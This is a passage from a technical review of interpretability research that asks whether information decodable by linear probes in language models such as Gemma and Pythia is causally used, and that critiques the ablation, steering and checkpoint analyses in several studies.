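| 4 | 0.042 | 87.6° | 87.9° |
| 6 | 0.051 | 87.1° | 86.7° |

Fadnavis and colleagues take the match to mean that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than a random direction would be. As geometry this is right. As evidence about what the model uses, it's weak, because nearly any two small subspaces in a space this large are almost perpendicular. The angle doesn't predict the damage either:

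| Deleted at layer 1 | Angle to the DAS subspace | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Top four principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 points |
| Directions chosen by LEACE | 86.8° | None |
| Probe | 87.9° | 0.6 points |

The top two rows are almost the same distance from the DAS subspace, but deleting one cuts Gemma's accuracy nearly in half, while deleting the other doesn't reduce it.

The paper proves that a large angle limits the damage. The proof assumes that the output depends on the activation only through the DAS subspace, that it changes smoothly, and that activations vary equally in all directions. The last assumption doesn't hold in real models. Fadnavis and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations for each of the 365 days and found that the variation among these averages effectively fills about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions. When variation is this concentrated, two subspaces can overlap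 only slightly and still share much of it.

An angle well below chance would be much more informative. The five DAS runs with four dimensions ended up only 12° to 34° apart, so separate searches found much the same subspace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares DAS subspaces across tasks about cyclic concepts with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces, and finds that around layers 16 to 20 the subspaces for the answer overlap far more than the random pairs do. In Gemma 2 2B itself, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds clusters of related subspaces among features that are active very often, while subspaces built from randomly chosen features have angles near 90°. The measure can therefore detect a relationship between subspaces, but it detected none for the date probe.

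Small departures from chance are harder to interpret because Fadnavis and colleagues don't use a consistent value for chance. For four-dimensional subspaces in Gemma, they give 87.6°, 88.3° and 89.6° in different parts of the supplement.

Their check across layers is also limited. They measured the angle for probes at all 26 layers, but only against the DAS subspace from layer 1, which they had picked because the *probe* did best there. Using attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, they found the largest effect on the answer at layer 24, with a score of 1.90 compared with 0.14 at layer 1. They don't report a DAS search at layer 24.

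### Do probes and mediators have to differ?

Fadnavis and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for why the two subspaces come apart. Let *z* be the property, centred so that its average is zero, and let *f*(*h*) be some measure of the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. The best linear probe for *z* points along:

*v* ∝ Σ⁻¹*c*

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations and *c* is the average of *hz*, which measures how the activations vary with the property. The formula has no term for the output.

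Now delete a single direction *u* instead. If *g* is the gradient of *f*, the change in the output is roughly:

*f*(*h*) − *f*(*h* − *u*(*u* · *h*)) ≈ (*u* · *h*)(*u* · *g*)

If the activations vary equally in all directions, the average squared change is proportional to *u*ᵀ*Gu*, where *G* is the average of *gg*ᵀ. The most damaging direction is then the top eigenvector of *G*. *G* depends on how the output responds to the activation, and the property *z* doesn't appear in it. The probe and the mediator coincide only when Σ⁻¹*c* is that eigenvector, and Fadnavis and colleagues see no structural reason to expect this in a deep network.

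Training might align *c* and *g*, though, because it pushes a network to respond to useful information wherever that information is. In the simplest case, activations vary equally in all directions, the property is stored along one direction *w*, and the model computes its output from *w* · *h*. Then *c* and *g* both point along *w*, and the probe finds exactly the direction that the model uses. The formulas show that a probe and a mediator *can* differ, but whether they do in a given model has to be tested.

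There is a more ordinary reason to expect a mismatch on duration questions. The probe predicts where one date falls in the year, but the answer depends on the difference between two dates. The model could plausibly represent that difference separately, and a probe for a single date would then miss it.

The assumptions don't fit the DAS subspace well either. The argument approximates the output as linear, so the effects of deleting different directions should roughly add up. Deleting the four DAS directions one at a time raises the loss by between 0.08 and 0.51, for a total of 1.16, but deleting them together raises it by 68.8, 59 times as much. Fadnavis and colleagues also tested the gradient argument directly by computing *g* for 332 prompts. The top four gradient directions were 85.3° from the DAS subspace, slightly closer than expected by chance, and deleting them lowered performance by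 6 points. Gradients therefore account for a little of what the search found, but most of it remains unexplained.

### Eight checkpoints of Pythia

In the main text, Fadnavis and colleagues write that the probe works on Pythia-1.4B at step 0 while three other things emerge only as training proceeds: attention heads tuned to month-long intervals, a circular arrangement of dates, and the drop in accuracy from DAS ablation. These are the numbers in the supplement:

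| Step | Layer | Probe R² | Tuned heads | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0.956 | 133 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.956 | 133 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 14 | 0.953 | 139 | 0.001 |
| 128 | 12 | 0.960 | 119 | 0.003 |
| 512 | 23 | 0.983 | 50 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.995 | 46 | 0.021 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.998 | 44 | 0.070 |
| 143,000 | 4 | 0.998 | 62 | 0.063 |

The table has no column for the DAS drop because the paper doesn't report it for any Pythia checkpoint. The paper also doesn't report Pythia's accuracy on the duration questions, even for the finished model, or the number of seeds for a DAS search. The main text refers to the supplement for the DAS result, but the supplement covers only the probe, the heads and the circularity. The paper therefore gives no numbers for the claim that matters most here, that the model starts to use the date causally only after the probe succeeds.

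The number of tuned heads in this table falls from 133 at step 0 to 62 at the end. Fadnavis and colleagues take a head's attention score for every pair of days in the year and average the scores over all pairs that are the same number of days apart. A head counts as tuned if one of these intervals stands out from the others by at least three standard deviations. In Gemma, 24 of 208 heads meet this criterion, and the intervals that stand out cluster around 30 and 61 days, or one and two months. In their figure caption, they call the 133 heads at step 0 spurious.

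That's probably right, but then the test lets in many spurious heads. It counts only the most extreme of each head's 364 intervals. If the values were independent and normally distributed, that interval would pass the threshold about 63% of the time. Neighbouring intervals are correlated, which lowers the figure, and 133 of Pythia's 384 heads (35%) passed. The final count of 62 could also include many false positives. Real month-sized steps should cluster near 30 and 61 days, as they do in Gemma, so the intervals would help identify false positives, but the paper doesn't list Pythia's intervals.

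A head can also have the pattern without contributing to the answer. In Gemma, deleting the ten top-ranked heads together caused a 17.2-point drop, but almost all of the increase in loss came from four heads in earlier layers. The six in layers 23 to 25 had little effect. Across all of Gemma's heads, the strength of the pattern was almost uncorrelated with importance as measured by attribution patching (rank correlation 0.035).

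Circularity is the most convincing of the three. Fadnavis and colleagues average the activations for each day of the year and compute how similar each day is to every other. They then average the similarities of pairs the same number of days apart, which gives a curve of similarity against distance. If the days lay on a perfect circle, this curve would be a single wave with a period of one year. The circularity score is the share of the curve's power in that wave. The score doesn't use a probe, so fitting can't inflate it. It is 0.063 in the final model, compared with 0.012 ± 0.005 for shuffled data. The activations seem to become more circular during training.

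The timing is much less certain. Between steps 1,000 and 50,000, the score rises from 0.021 to 0.070, a little more than threefold. Fadnavis and colleagues describe this as a 37-fold rise, but that figure roughly matches the rise from step 0. By step 1,000 the score had already grown tenfold, although it was still less than two standard deviations above the value for shuffled data, assuming that value is similar at both checkpoints. They used none of the 48 public Pythia checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 50,000.

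The choice of layer also makes the series harder to interpret. Circularity was measured at each checkpoint in the layer where the probe worked best, so the comparison moves from layer 11 at step 1,000 to layer 3 at step 50,000. Some of the rise could come from the change of layer. Measuring every layer at every checkpoint would settle this, and it shouldn't have taken much more work, since probes had already been fitted at every layer.

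They also tested for loops in the shape of Gemma's activations. They found nothing beyond chance in the raw activations, and a clear loop only after projecting the activations onto the probe's directions. But they had trained the probe to place dates on a circle, so a successful probe should produce a loop. The step-0 probe on Pythia would very likely pass the same test.

### A model that can't do the task has no accuracy to lose

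Suppose Fadnavis and colleagues had published a DAS drop for every Pythia checkpoint, and that it was zero at step 0 and large by step 143,000. This still wouldn't show that the date was decodable before the model used it. The drop is a difference between two accuracies, and neither can be negative:

drop = accuracy intact − accuracy ablated ≤ accuracy intact

At step 0 Pythia outputs essentially arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its accuracy on duration questions is practically zero. Until the model starts getting answers right, ablation can't lower its accuracy noticeably, whatever the activations contain. This floor effect guarantees that the probe will seem to work before the model uses the representation.

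In the trained models, the DAS ablation removes nearly all the accuracy. The drops were 42 points out of 42, 44 out of 44, 51 out of 51 and 45 out of 51. If the same held for Pythia, a graph of the DAS drop over training would mostly match the graph of its accuracy, so it would show when Pythia learned to answer duration questions but not when the date became a mediator.

Elsewhere in the paper, Fadnavis and colleagues handle this problem correctly. They excluded a task about capital cities because Gemma 2 2B got none of 50 prompts right, which left the effect of an ablation undefined. They also call one set of date templates untestable because Gemma scored 0% on it. By the same rule, they should exclude any Pythia checkpoint that scores 0%, which presumably means all the early ones.

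Swapping can also produce a floor effect. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) includes a control that runs standard DAS on OLMo2-7B with random weights. The search looks for a direction that carries the year and controls the tense of the verb, and its success rate is 0% at every layer. This is good evidence that the search can't create such a direction where none exists. It is little evidence about whether random activations distinguish one year from another, because a network that can't produce the right verb will also fail to produce the swapped one.

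At minimum, a study would need to report accuracy at each checkpoint and compare it with a baseline. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and Fadnavis and colleagues mention reading the first token of the answer as an integer but don't say how they scored the rest. If a correct first digit was enough, a model that always answered "1" would be right about 30% of the time on durations spread evenly between 1 and 364 days. Gemma's 42% would then be much less impressive, and a Pythia checkpoint could score well above zero without doing any date arithmetic.

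A better approach is to measure something that can change before the top answer does. For the swap from June 22nd to July 22nd, a researcher can measure the shift in the log-odds of the new answer, 129, against the old one, 99, summing over the tokens of each number, and compare it with the shift from random swaps of the same size. At step 0 the two shifts should be similar. If the June-to-July swap reliably favoured 129 at step 512, the date would already be influencing the output in the right direction, even if the model's top answer was still wrong every time. If the swap had no such effect until step 50,000, that would be evidence of a delay, because this measure could have shown an effect earlier.

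## Does decodable information come before causal effect across language-model pretraining?

Researchers probed language models during training well before Pythia existed. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a two-layer LSTM on Wikipedia for 50 epochs (complete passes through the data) and fitted probes for part of speech, word meaning and topic after every epoch. The probe scores stayed almost flat while the model kept improving, so Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes were not useful for studying how a model learns. They instead measured how closely the model's activations resembled those of a separate network trained to predict each property, and found that the model learned parts of speech before topics. Their probes may have started too late, because the model had processed 227 million tokens by the end of the first epoch.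 In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed 290 checkpoints of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, starting from step 0. The steepest gains came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, by which time BERT had processed only about 133 million tokens.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also found that probes could score well before any training. On random weights, their probes for parts of speech and for coreference (which words refer to the same thing) scored above 60% on F1, which combines precision and recall. So they also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. They compared each checkpoint's codelength with that of the untrained network. By this measure, the representation of parts of speech kept improving after the F1 score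 had levelled off. They describe their study as correlational, and neither they nor Saphra and Lopez intervened on the activations, so these studies don't show when the models began to use the information the probes decoded.

### Probing and steering the same models

Xun's *Lagged Coupling*, a September 2026 preprint, probes and steers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 onwards. It uses four families of tasks. One tests only the contrast between answer formats, and the other three add distracting cues, set the correct answer against a learned prior, or add related but wrong material. This makes 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and family.

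Xun takes three measurements for each. One is the AUROC of a linear probe for the answer. Another is an AUROC for the model's own output, based on this margin:

margin = logit of the designated answer − highest logit of any other token

If the output contains information about the answer, this margin should be higher on prompts where the designated answer is right. The last measure is the z-score for steering along the probe's direction rather than a random direction.

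The probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every size and every checkpoint. The output takes much longer. Xun gives complete series for four sizes:

| Step | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 0.569 | 0.524 |
| 8,000 | 0.527 | 0.621 | 0.570 | 0.561 |
| 32,000 | 0.607 | 0.791 | 0.875 | 0.752 |
| 143,000 | 0.711 | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.909 |

Steering has little effect throughout. Xun reports one z-score for each model at each checkpoint, and 43 of the 48 lie between −2 and 2. Xun concludes that models represent the answer first, express it in their output later, and respond to steering last, if at all.

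The gap between the probe and the output is the stronger half of this evidence. At step 1,000, a linear classifier can separate the prompts almost perfectly, while the 12B model's own margin barely separates them. But without a step-0 checkpoint or a tokens-only baseline, Xun can't rule out that the wording of the prompts alone reveals the label. In that case, the table would show only how long Pythia takes to learn the tasks.

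Xun also claims that the output develops later in larger models. The table doesn't really support this, since the 1B model is the slowest of the four and the 6.9B model is ahead of the 2.8B model at step 32,000.

### What the steering grid contains

If steering had no effect, about 4.6% of z-scores would still fall outside ±2, which is 2.2 of the 48, and Xun found five. With 48 independent tests, chance alone would produce five or more about 7% of the time, so the number of significant results is weak evidence of any effect.

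Four of the five are negative, meaning that a push towards the correct answer made the model favour it less, and all four come from steps 1,000 and 2,000. At those two checkpoints, the z-scores are negative for all six models and average −1.39. Twelve independent results would all be negative by chance only once in 4,096 times. From step 8,000 onwards, the average is +0.33.

So steering may well have had a causal effect at the earliest checkpoints, but in the wrong direction, which doesn't count as use even though it differs from having no effect. This may be because Pythia's output matrix was still reorganising at the time. But the pattern was found only by looking over the finished grid, and results from neighbouring checkpoints of the same model may not be independent, so it needs testing on new data.

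The later null results are hard to interpret because Xun's standard push has a fixed length of 1 while the activations grow. In the 12B model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction rises from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at step 143,000, so the push goes from about 26 times that size to less than half of it. Xun reports that stronger pushes didn't help either, but doesn't list their strengths.

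The effects are tiny. The largest change in the margin anywhere in the grid is 0.016 logits, whereas a typical random push changes it by 0.0286 in the 6.9B model and 0.0328 in the 12B model. The only significant positive result is a z-score of 2.49 for the 12B model at step 8,000. Assuming that random pushes have an average effect close to zero, an effect of 0.016 or less could reach that score only if their standard deviation were at most about 0.006, far below the typical change of 0.0328. Averaging over many prompts might account for the difference, but Xun doesn't explain it.

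### The write-in ratio

Xun explains the lag with a quantity called write-in:

write-in = *e*(1) / *C*

Here *e*(1) is the change in the margin from a push of length 1, and *C* is the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction. In the three largest models, write-in ends at or below 0.11%, while *C* grows 38- to 57-fold. Xun takes this to mean that the model stores the answer more and more strongly along this direction but uses it less and less.

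The ratio can't support that conclusion. It divides logits by a length in activation space, so it isn't a percentage of anything. It also shrinks as *C* grows, even if the later layers respond exactly as before. For example, if a push of length 1 always changes the margin by 0.01 and *C* rises from 0.04 to 2, write-in falls from 0.25 to 0.005.

*Multiplying* the response by the size of the natural signal estimates how much that signal contributes to the output. In the same example, this contribution rises from 0.0004 to 0.02, so the model would be relying on the direction fifty times as much. For the finished 12B model, Xun's figures give a response of about 0.0023 logits per unit of length and a contribution of about 0.005 logits, both far below the noise. Xun's intervention detected no influence along the probe's direction, but any influence could still have grown, shrunk or stayed the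 same.

### The registered hypotheses

Xun fixed two hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the data. The first was that the onset of controllability shifts with model size. The estimated slope was +0.24 (95% confidence interval −0.60 to 0.87). The second was that the models pass a series of milestones in a consistent direction during training. Three of the six sizes supported one of the registered outcomes and three supported neither, so there was no majority. Xun reports both hypotheses as indeterminate under the rules. About 35% of the combinations moved backwards on the development index.

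The claim that decodability comes first also rests partly on a count of "pattern-1" combinations. In all 11, the probe reached its milestone before the other measures did. But Xun defines a pattern-1 combination as one whose milestones occur in the "canonical order", which may guarantee this result. The count also excludes more than 90% of the 192 combinations. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2 found smaller effects in the same direction, and Xun's rules allow it a verdict no stronger than "weak".

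### A property that the probe can't find at first

In another September preprint, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) chose a property that is much harder to get from the words alone. Each prompt lists several pairs, such as six people and a one-word task for each, followed by some distracting text and a question about one person's task. There are 25 possible tasks, and every prompt pairs people and tasks afresh, so the person's name gives no clue to the answer.

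A probe that can detect which six tasks appear in the prompt, but not which one belongs to the person the question asks about, would be right one time in six (16.7%). Ravulapalli and Chadha use this as their main baseline, which is much stricter than the 4% expected from guessing among all 25 tasks. A probe can beat it reliably only if the activations link the name in the question to the right pair.

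Ravulapalli and Chadha ran a second, independent implementation of this task on every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, always reading the same layer. Probe accuracy rose from 26.1% at the first checkpoint to 97.2%, while the model's own accuracy reached 61.0%. Pythia-410M showed no clear rise. Xun's probes probably succeed from the start because of the tasks Xun chose, and high decodability at step 1,000 probably isn't a general feature of Pythia.

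They also planned in advance to test whether the probe's accuracy starts rising before the model's does. The estimated lag was 0.061 decades, which puts the model's onset at about 1.15 times the training step of the probe's. The confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.63 times, so the data are compatible with no lag. The probe was already above the baseline at the first checkpoint, so its true onset could be earlier than the test could detect. They did find that the gap between the two accuracy curves widened by about 18 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training steps.

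### Steering towards the right answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha then tried to repair the model's mistakes by steering. For each wrong answer, they took a unit vector *u* pointing from the answer the model gave towards a target answer, using the probe's weights for the two, and changed the activation *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* + 0.5 ‖*h*‖ *u*

So the push is half as long as the activation itself. In one condition, which they call the oracle, the target is the true answer. In another, the target is whatever the probe predicts. A random direction of the same length serves as the control. These are the numbers of mistakes that each one repaired:

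| Model | Step | Mistakes | True answer | Probe's answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 (3%) | 3 (1%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 298 | 239 (80%) | 56 (19%) | 12 (4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 271 | 241 (89%) | 174 (64%) | 21 (8%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 5 (2%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 214 | 98 (46%) | 35 (16%) | 7 (3%) |
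| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 182 | 159 (87%) | 100 (55%) | 15 (8%) |

A researcher who steered only towards the probe's answer could easily conclude that Pythia-1.4B became steerable only towards the end of training. At step 8,000, this steering slightly lowered the model's accuracy over all prompts, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At step 143,000, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

The oracle results rule this out for the 1.4B model. By step 8,000, a push towards the true answer already fixed four out of five mistakes, so the later layers were responding well, but the target predicted by the probe was often wrong.

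The totals give a minimum for how often the probe was wrong. When the probe's answer is the true one, the two conditions are the same intervention, so they must have the same result. The difference of 183 repairs at step 8,000 therefore comes entirely from prompts where the probe was wrong, which means it was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 mistakes, or 61%. By the same argument, it was wrong on at least 67 of 271 at the end, or 25%. Ravulapalli and Chadha didn't save the result for each prompt, which would have given the exact numbers.

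On a separate set of 400 prompts, most of the improvement in oracle steering came before the probe got better on Pythia-1.4B's mistakes. Between steps 1,000 and 8,000, the success rate of oracle steering rose from 3% to 80%, while the probe was right on 23% of the mistakes at both steps (75 of 330 and 74 of 321). By step 143,000, the probe was right on 83% of the mistakes (225 of 272), while oracle steering had risen only to 89%.

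In Pythia-1.4B, steering towards the right answer began to affect the output before the probe could find the right answer on most of the model's mistakes. This is the reverse of the order in Xun's title. In Pythia-6.9B, both kinds of steering improved substantially after step 8,000, so the order is less clear.

The oracle condition has limits. The researchers supply the correct answer, so the repairs show that a route from that layer to the output works, but not that the model normally uses it. The layer also changes from one checkpoint to another. The failure at step 1,000 may be due to poor directions, since they come from a probe that was still performing badly.

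Steering worked here but did almost nothing for Xun. The tasks and directions differed, but the difference in strength could easily explain much of the gap. If every direction in the finished 12B model carried about as much signal as the one Xun's probe found, the activation, with its 5,120 dimensions, would have a length of about 2.16 × √5,120, or 155. By this rough estimate, Xun's push of length 1 was less than 1% of the activation's length, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha used 50%. However, large pushes, like zeroing, can put a network into unnatural states.

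### A correct probe on a wrong answer

By the end of training, the second implementation's probe finds the right pairing on 95% of the prompts that Pythia-1.4B gets wrong. It is tempting to infer that the information reaches the activations and then gets lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample with two classes, 0 and 1, that are equally common. The hidden state is just the correct class, and the model computes one logit for each:

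| Correct class | Hidden state | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is always right, even when the model is wrong. The output scores also distinguish the two classes, because the logit for class 1 is −2 when the correct answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model's errors come from a badly placed threshold, and adding 1.5 to that logit would make every answer correct.

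The general point follows from how the quantities depend on each other. Let *Z* be the correct answer, *R* the final hidden state, *S* the logits and *A* the model's answer. The model computes *S* from *R* and *A* from *S*, and neither step can add information about *Z*. If *H* stands for the uncertainty that remains, then:

*H*(*Z* | *R*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *S*) ≤ *H*(*Z* | *A*)

A researcher who compares a probe's accuracy with the model's is comparing *R* with *A*, but has to compare *R* with *S* to show that the output matrix discards information.

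Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on Pythia-1.4B by training one classifier on the final hidden state and another on the logits of the 25 possible answers. The two performed about equally well on 193 mistakes at step 143,000. Log loss was 0.007 lower for the logits classifier, with a confidence interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher, so there was no sign that information is lost between the hidden state and the logits. But the classifiers were right on only 14% and 18% of the mistakes, close to what one would get by guessing among the six tasks in the prompt. With only 20 training examples per class, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

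It also starts at the last layer, and much of the loss may come earlier. In Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the final layer ends up at about 38%, 32 points below a probe on the best layer. The final layer might lack the information, or might still hold it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

Xun's output measure avoids the threshold problem. In the two-logit example, the margin for class 1 is −2 or −1, so its AUROC is 1 even though the model's accuracy is 50%. An output AUROC of 0.524 at step 1,000 is therefore better evidence than low accuracy would be that the answer hasn't reached the output. However, a classifier on all the logits might find information that this margin doesn't capture.

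### Small transformers learning arithmetic

In a February 2026 preprint, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa looked for the same kind of lead in a more controlled setting. Billa trained small transformers on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps. A task counted as learned once accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. At each checkpoint, Billa used a linear probe on the last layer to predict the next character of the correct answer.

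Billa reports probe scores for five model sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, at the last checkpoint before each task was learned. The probe scored higher than the model in all 40 cases. These are the ranges across the five sizes for some of the tasks, at medium difficulty:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying five digits | 0.00–0.47 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Parity of six bits | 0.42–0.49 | 0.87–0.94 |
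| Sorting five digits | 0.31–0.50 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.29–0.49 | 0.75–0.84 |

The columns aren't comparable, as Billa acknowledges. The model is scored on the whole answer, while the probe is scored on each character. If its errors were independent, a probe that was right on 81% of characters would get all five digits of a copied sequence right only about 35% of the time.

The parity scores are even less impressive than they look, because the models write their answers as ODD or EVEN, one letter at a time. If the activations contained nothing about parity, a probe would still get the first letter right half the time and could predict the remaining letters from the ones already written. It would miss one letter in seven on average (ODD has three letters and EVEN has four), for a score of 0.857. If Billa's probes cover every letter and are given the correct earlier ones, as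 the description suggests, a score of 0.87 is barely above what spelling alone would give. The same calculation gives 0.909 for comparing two numbers, where the answers are nearly always LESS or GREATER and the probes score 0.94 to 0.97. This may also be why Billa found high probe scores for comparisons at initialisation.

The evidence from sorting is stronger. With 98% decoding accuracy per digit, we would expect about 90% of five-digit answers to be entirely correct, but the models got at most 50% right. They seem to have contained information about the sorted order that did not yet show in their answers.

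The scores don't show how long the information had been decodable, because they come from a single checkpoint, usually 100 steps before the model passed 50% accuracy. They show only a difference in level, and Billa doesn't give the step at which each probe first succeeded. The log-probability of the correct answer also passed the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy reached 50%. The probe's lead over log-probability might therefore be much shorter than its lead over accuracy, or there might be none.

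The models eventually learned 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size, and Billa stopped one of the other two runs early. Because the models almost never failed, the experiment can't show how often a probe scores high on a task the model never learns. Billa also didn't test the probes' directions with steering or ablation.

The preprint's best-known number, a lead of about 49,000 steps in Pythia-2.8B, doesn't come from a probe. It comes from RankMe, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively fill:

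RankMe = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the *i*-th singular value as a share of the total. On a set of logical deduction problems, RankMe collapsed by step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. The model got none of the problems right until after step 10,000, then got 24% right at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. But RankMe collapses within the first few hundred steps on every benchmark Billa tried in Pythia, so the collapse will look like an early warning of anything the model learns later. The same problem affects the finding that RankMe changed first for every hard task in the small transformers, because Billa had classed the tasks as easy or hard by when the models learned them.

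### Eight model families

*Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Kennesaw State University, covers far more models. It examines 27 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, across eight model families, giving 216 combinations. Linear probes at every layer measure how much information about the answers is decodable. This measure tracked the models' accuracy most closely where accuracy jumped or rose weakly, and less closely where it improved smoothly. In the families and subjects with strong jumps, changes in the probe results tended to line up with the jump.

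The thesis studies gains "under scaling", and its 37 "checkpoints" appear to be finished models of different sizes, so its results aren't evidence about training. When it describes information appearing earlier, it means at a shallower layer. Its abstract doesn't report how often decodable information preceded an improvement in behaviour. The alignment it reports suggests that decodable information and behaviour often change together as models get larger, but larger models aren't later stages in the training of smaller ones.

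*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) may get closer to the question. It uses crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for several checkpoints at once, and tracks when those features become causally important for a task. It appeared at the ACL conference, so it has been peer reviewed, unlike the 2026 preprints. Sharing features across checkpoints matters because the directions found by separate probes keep moving. In BERT, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that these directions turned by about 45° between neighbouring checkpoints when learning was fastest, and still by 5° to 20° at the end. A change in the effect of steering can therefore come from a change in the probe's direction as well as in how the model responds.

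The probing studies differ most in what they tried to decode and how early they started:

| Study | Target | Earliest checkpoint | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saphra and Lopez | Part of speech, word meaning, topic | End of the first epoch | Part of speech before topic; no causal test |
| Müller-Eberstein and colleagues | Nine language tasks | Step 0 | Steepest gains by step 10,000; no causal test |
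| Xun | Correct answer in four task families | Step 1,000 | Probe before output; no reliable benefit from steering |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Which task belongs to which person | Step 1,000 for steering | No detectable lag between probe and output; in Pythia-1.4B, response to the true answer before the probe could find it on most mistakes |
| Billa | Next character of an algorithmic answer | Initialisation | Probe ahead of accuracy just before learning; length of the lead unknown |
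| *Probing Representational Emergence in Large Language Models* | Answers in 27 exam subjects | None; apparently finished models | Probe and accuracy often change together with size; no order in training |

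## Does a failed intervention show that a representation is unused?

When Fadnavis and colleagues deleted their probe's directions from Gemma, accuracy barely fell, and Xun's steering barely changed Pythia's answers at most checkpoints. These models may still have been using the information the probes found, because an intervention that misses its target also has no effect. An intervention can miss in several ways.

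### Deleting a direction can leave the information in place

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that deleting a probe's direction can't show whether a model needs the information. Its example is a network that stores the same bit *y* in two coordinates, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe that relies on the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*). The old probe stops working, but a new probe can get *y* from the second coordinate, and so can the model.

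Jiang tested this on small networks with four layers and 128 dimensions, including transformers, LSTMs and versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Each network had to track one property of a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects, or how deeply nested the current bracket was. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe to what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy on parity and permutations, and almost a third on brackets. Because the information was still there, these losses don't show whether the networks needed it.

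Jiang then kept deleting the latest probe's direction and fitting a new probe to what remained, until new probes did no better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. The values in the table are averages over four training runs. The last two columns give the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss from random directions |
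|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 86% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18% (17%) | 98% | 2% |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 93% | 59% |

On parity and permutations, networks that were barely affected by the removal of one direction mostly failed when the whole set was removed. On brackets, the fairer comparison is at 32 directions, because deleting 100 of the transformer's 128 dimensions damages it whatever they contain. The transformer lost 83% when the 32 directions were deleted, compared with 4% for 32 random ones.

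The LSTM's result on parity is harder to interpret. After the deletion, new probes could still read parity with 86% accuracy, but the network had lost nearly all its own accuracy, so the removal of parity can't fully explain that loss. The random subspaces may also contain much less of the network's activity than the deleted ones, as they did in Gemma.

The figure of 66 directions also doesn't mean that the activation holds 66 copies of the parity bit. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the diagonal direction (1, 1) removes *y* completely in one step. More generally, deleting the direction between the averages of two classes makes those averages coincide. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that a linear probe fitted with a standard loss then does no better than a constant guess. Fadnavis and colleagues applied that team's method, LEACE, to dates in Gemma, so redundancy within the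 activation is a weak objection to their null result. The objection that Fadnavis and colleagues may have edited only the last token still stands.

In one Mamba run on parity, Jiang deleted 23 directions, and new probes fell to 51% accuracy while the network's accuracy didn't drop. This doesn't establish that the representation was unused, because the edit was at the last of the four layers and the output depends only on the activations there. Since the network still answered correctly, the edited activations must still have contained parity in a form that a linear probe couldn't find. Jiang acknowledges that the method can't rule out nonlinear information in general.

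In larger networks, the deletion was rarely complete. Across the pretrained models, the accuracy of new probes fell to chance after the deletion in only 4 of 16 runs. Still, in a version of Pythia-160M fine-tuned on parity, deleting 256 of 768 dimensions removed 71% of the above-chance accuracy, while deleting random dimensions removed 2%.

### The wrong layer or the wrong token

The layer where a probe does best can be a poor place to intervene. When Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% at layer 23, but deleting the probe's direction there reduced the model's performance by only 0.7 percentage points. The same procedure at layer 19 reduced it by 46 points. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, while deletion did the most damage at layer 7.

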